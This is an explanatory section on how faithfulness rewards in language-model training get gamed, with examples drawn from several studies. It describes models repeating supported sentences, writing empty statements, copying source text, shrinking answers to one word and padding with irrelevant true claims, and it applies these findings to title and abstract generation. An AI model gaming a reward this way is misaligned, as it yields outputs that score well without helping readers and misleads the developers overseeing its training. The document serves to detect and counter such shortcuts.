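A faithfulness reward can also encourage repetition. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models that write out their reasoning before they answer a question about a text. When the final answer was correct, Vectara's checker HHEM scored each sentence of the reasoning, giving 1 if the text supported it and −1 if not.

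A model could earn rewards for correct sentences that added nothing. In one example, the question was whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The model repeatedly stated who had directed each film. It mentioned both men's dates of birth but never compared the dates.

To prevent this, a program finds the earlier sentence closest in meaning to each new one. If the two are very similar and the checker accepts the new sentence, the reward drops by 0.2 for each time the reasoning has repeated the earlier one. The first repetition gets 0.8 instead of 1, and the fifth gets 0. The penalty never takes a correct sentence below 0, so repeating a fact still gets a higher reward than inventing one.

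For one model, removing this penalty lowered the average share of faithful answers only slightly, from 79.8% to 77.9%. Removing a separate penalty for repeated phrases lowered the share to 74.1%, so literal repetition seems to have been the larger problem.

The penalty for similar sentences would miss "A song was released", which adds no information even the first time a model writes it. Comparing each sentence with only the question would catch it, but would miss a fact from the passages that the model repeats ten times. A developer who trains a model to write long texts may need both tests.

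### Titles and abstracts

None of these experiments trained a model to write titles or abstracts, so applying their results to such texts is an inference. Vagueness and copying probably carry over to titles, while refusals and extreme shortening mostly do not.

The most obvious danger is that the model writes vaguely. The diary study of office workers fully supports "Study looks at lunchtime walks and sleep", and no checker should reject that sentence, but it leaves out what the study found. Roit and colleagues' summaries had already become vaguer, and broader wording can also overstate a study's scope.

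A title generator isn't given a question, so a developer could test for empty titles with a short description of the article's topic instead, such as "a study of lunchtime walks and sleep". Any title that the description alone supports would get no credit. The vague title would fail this test, while "Office workers who walked at lunch reported more sleep" would pass. I don't know of any experiments on this.

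A title is either copied or not, so p is now the share of titles that are copies, and the average reward over a large set of titles is still s_a + p(s_c − s_a). Copying matters less in titles than in long answers, because an alert that repeats an article's opening sentence may be what the reader needs.

The copied sentence may itself overclaim. Suppose the diary study were a full paper that concluded "Lunchtime walks improve sleep", although its results didn't support this. A best-match checker would give a nearly perfect score to a title that copied the conclusion. The faithfulness reward wouldn't favour this sentence over an accurate one from the same paper, but adding a reward for clicks probably would. Withholding credit for copying wouldn't solve the problem, since the model could paraphrase the conclusion as "Sleep improves with walks at lunch". As with abstracts, it is better to check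 the title against the methods and results.

The copy test is also unsuited to titles. The supported title for the diary study was "Office workers who walked at lunch reported 11 minutes more sleep, but the cause is unclear". It would count as copied and get no credit, because nine of its 16 words form a run that appears in the study. "Lunchtime walks added 11 minutes to office workers' reported sleep" would pass, because it shares no run of five words with the study. If the checker then missed the causal claim, training would favour this overclaim over the supported title.

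A reward for novelty has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues built a system at Baidu that counts the character changes needed to turn a new headline into the editor's, then divides by the length of the longer headline. This discourages the model from copying the editor's headline, but changing "linked to" to "caused by" can raise the score as much as a harmless change of the same size.

Refusals should be rare in title generation, because there is always an article to describe and a program can reject any output that isn't a title. Refusals could return if the developer let the model show the original alerts instead, but they would do less harm. Titles are also too short for a model to cut them from 74 words to 14.

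Abstracts are more like long answers than titles are. A model could get a perfect score by describing the methods at length and leaving out the main result, which is harder to state correctly. It could also surround one causal overclaim with safe sentences about the participants to keep its average score high. Scoring each sentence separately would help with this if the checker rejected the overclaim. For a one-sentence title, comparing sentences is the same as comparing whole outputs, so that part of the method would make no difference.

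### Held-out checkers and simple counts

A checker that wasn't used in training doesn't catch every shortcut. After Llama-3.1-8B had learned to write "A song was released", a second checker correctly accepted 99.8% of its authored sentences, because they were supported.

Simple counts can help detect a model that raises its reward without becoming more faithful. Pham and colleagues flagged a model if its rate of copying, empty sentences or refusals rose more than three percentage points above the original model's, or if its answers fell below 85% of the original model's length. For titles, a developer could also count how many name the people studied or state a result.

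How empty outputs are scored can matter more than the training does. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a Llama model with five published methods for making models more truthful. These methods mostly concern truth rather than faithfulness to one source, but they have the same weaknesses. After training with one method, the model gave answers of about one word. Its precision (the share of its claims that web searches supported) on one set of questions was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out. The researchers recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside any score.

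### A separate reward for content

Rewarding the amount of detail is not enough to keep outputs useful. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model to give long answers whose claims a program checked against web search results. They compared several rewards:

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
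|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers less useful, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A reward for overall quality, given when an LLM judge rated the new answer above a reference answer, largely prevented this.

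Amatya and colleagues did not reproduce these gains, but they used only about a tenth of the original training, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. They found that the reward still rose with the number of irrelevant claims when the quality term was included, because that term was small compared with the precision term. It may be safer to make one reward conditional on the other, as *HARPO* did by withholding the writing reward from any summary with a marked passage.

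*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that avoided mistakes by giving brief, uninformative answers. It also reports that attempts to reward fuller answers led to a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy.

A title's content reward should depend on whether the title states the main finding, not on how many details it includes. A second model could judge this, and the title would get the reward only if the checker also classified it as supported by the source.

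### Human spot checks

People should read some of the titles that the checker accepted, since most of the remaining overclaims will be among them. If they read 200 accepted titles and find no overclaims, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. If they find ten, it is probably between 2% and 9%.

The checker may be too lenient or too strict. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, it accepted many summaries that people rejected. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, the automatic scorer was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. That scorer was too strict, so its scores understated the models' precision.

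Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did no human checks, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. Comparing a title with one article should cost much less than checking dozens of facts on the web. The readers should also say whether the title leaves out the main finding or an important caveat, since a vague title would otherwise pass.

These checks are most useful early in training. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on the reward alone, its answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and its copy share passed 70% by the halfway point. Anyone who read a few dozen answers at either stage would probably have noticed the change.
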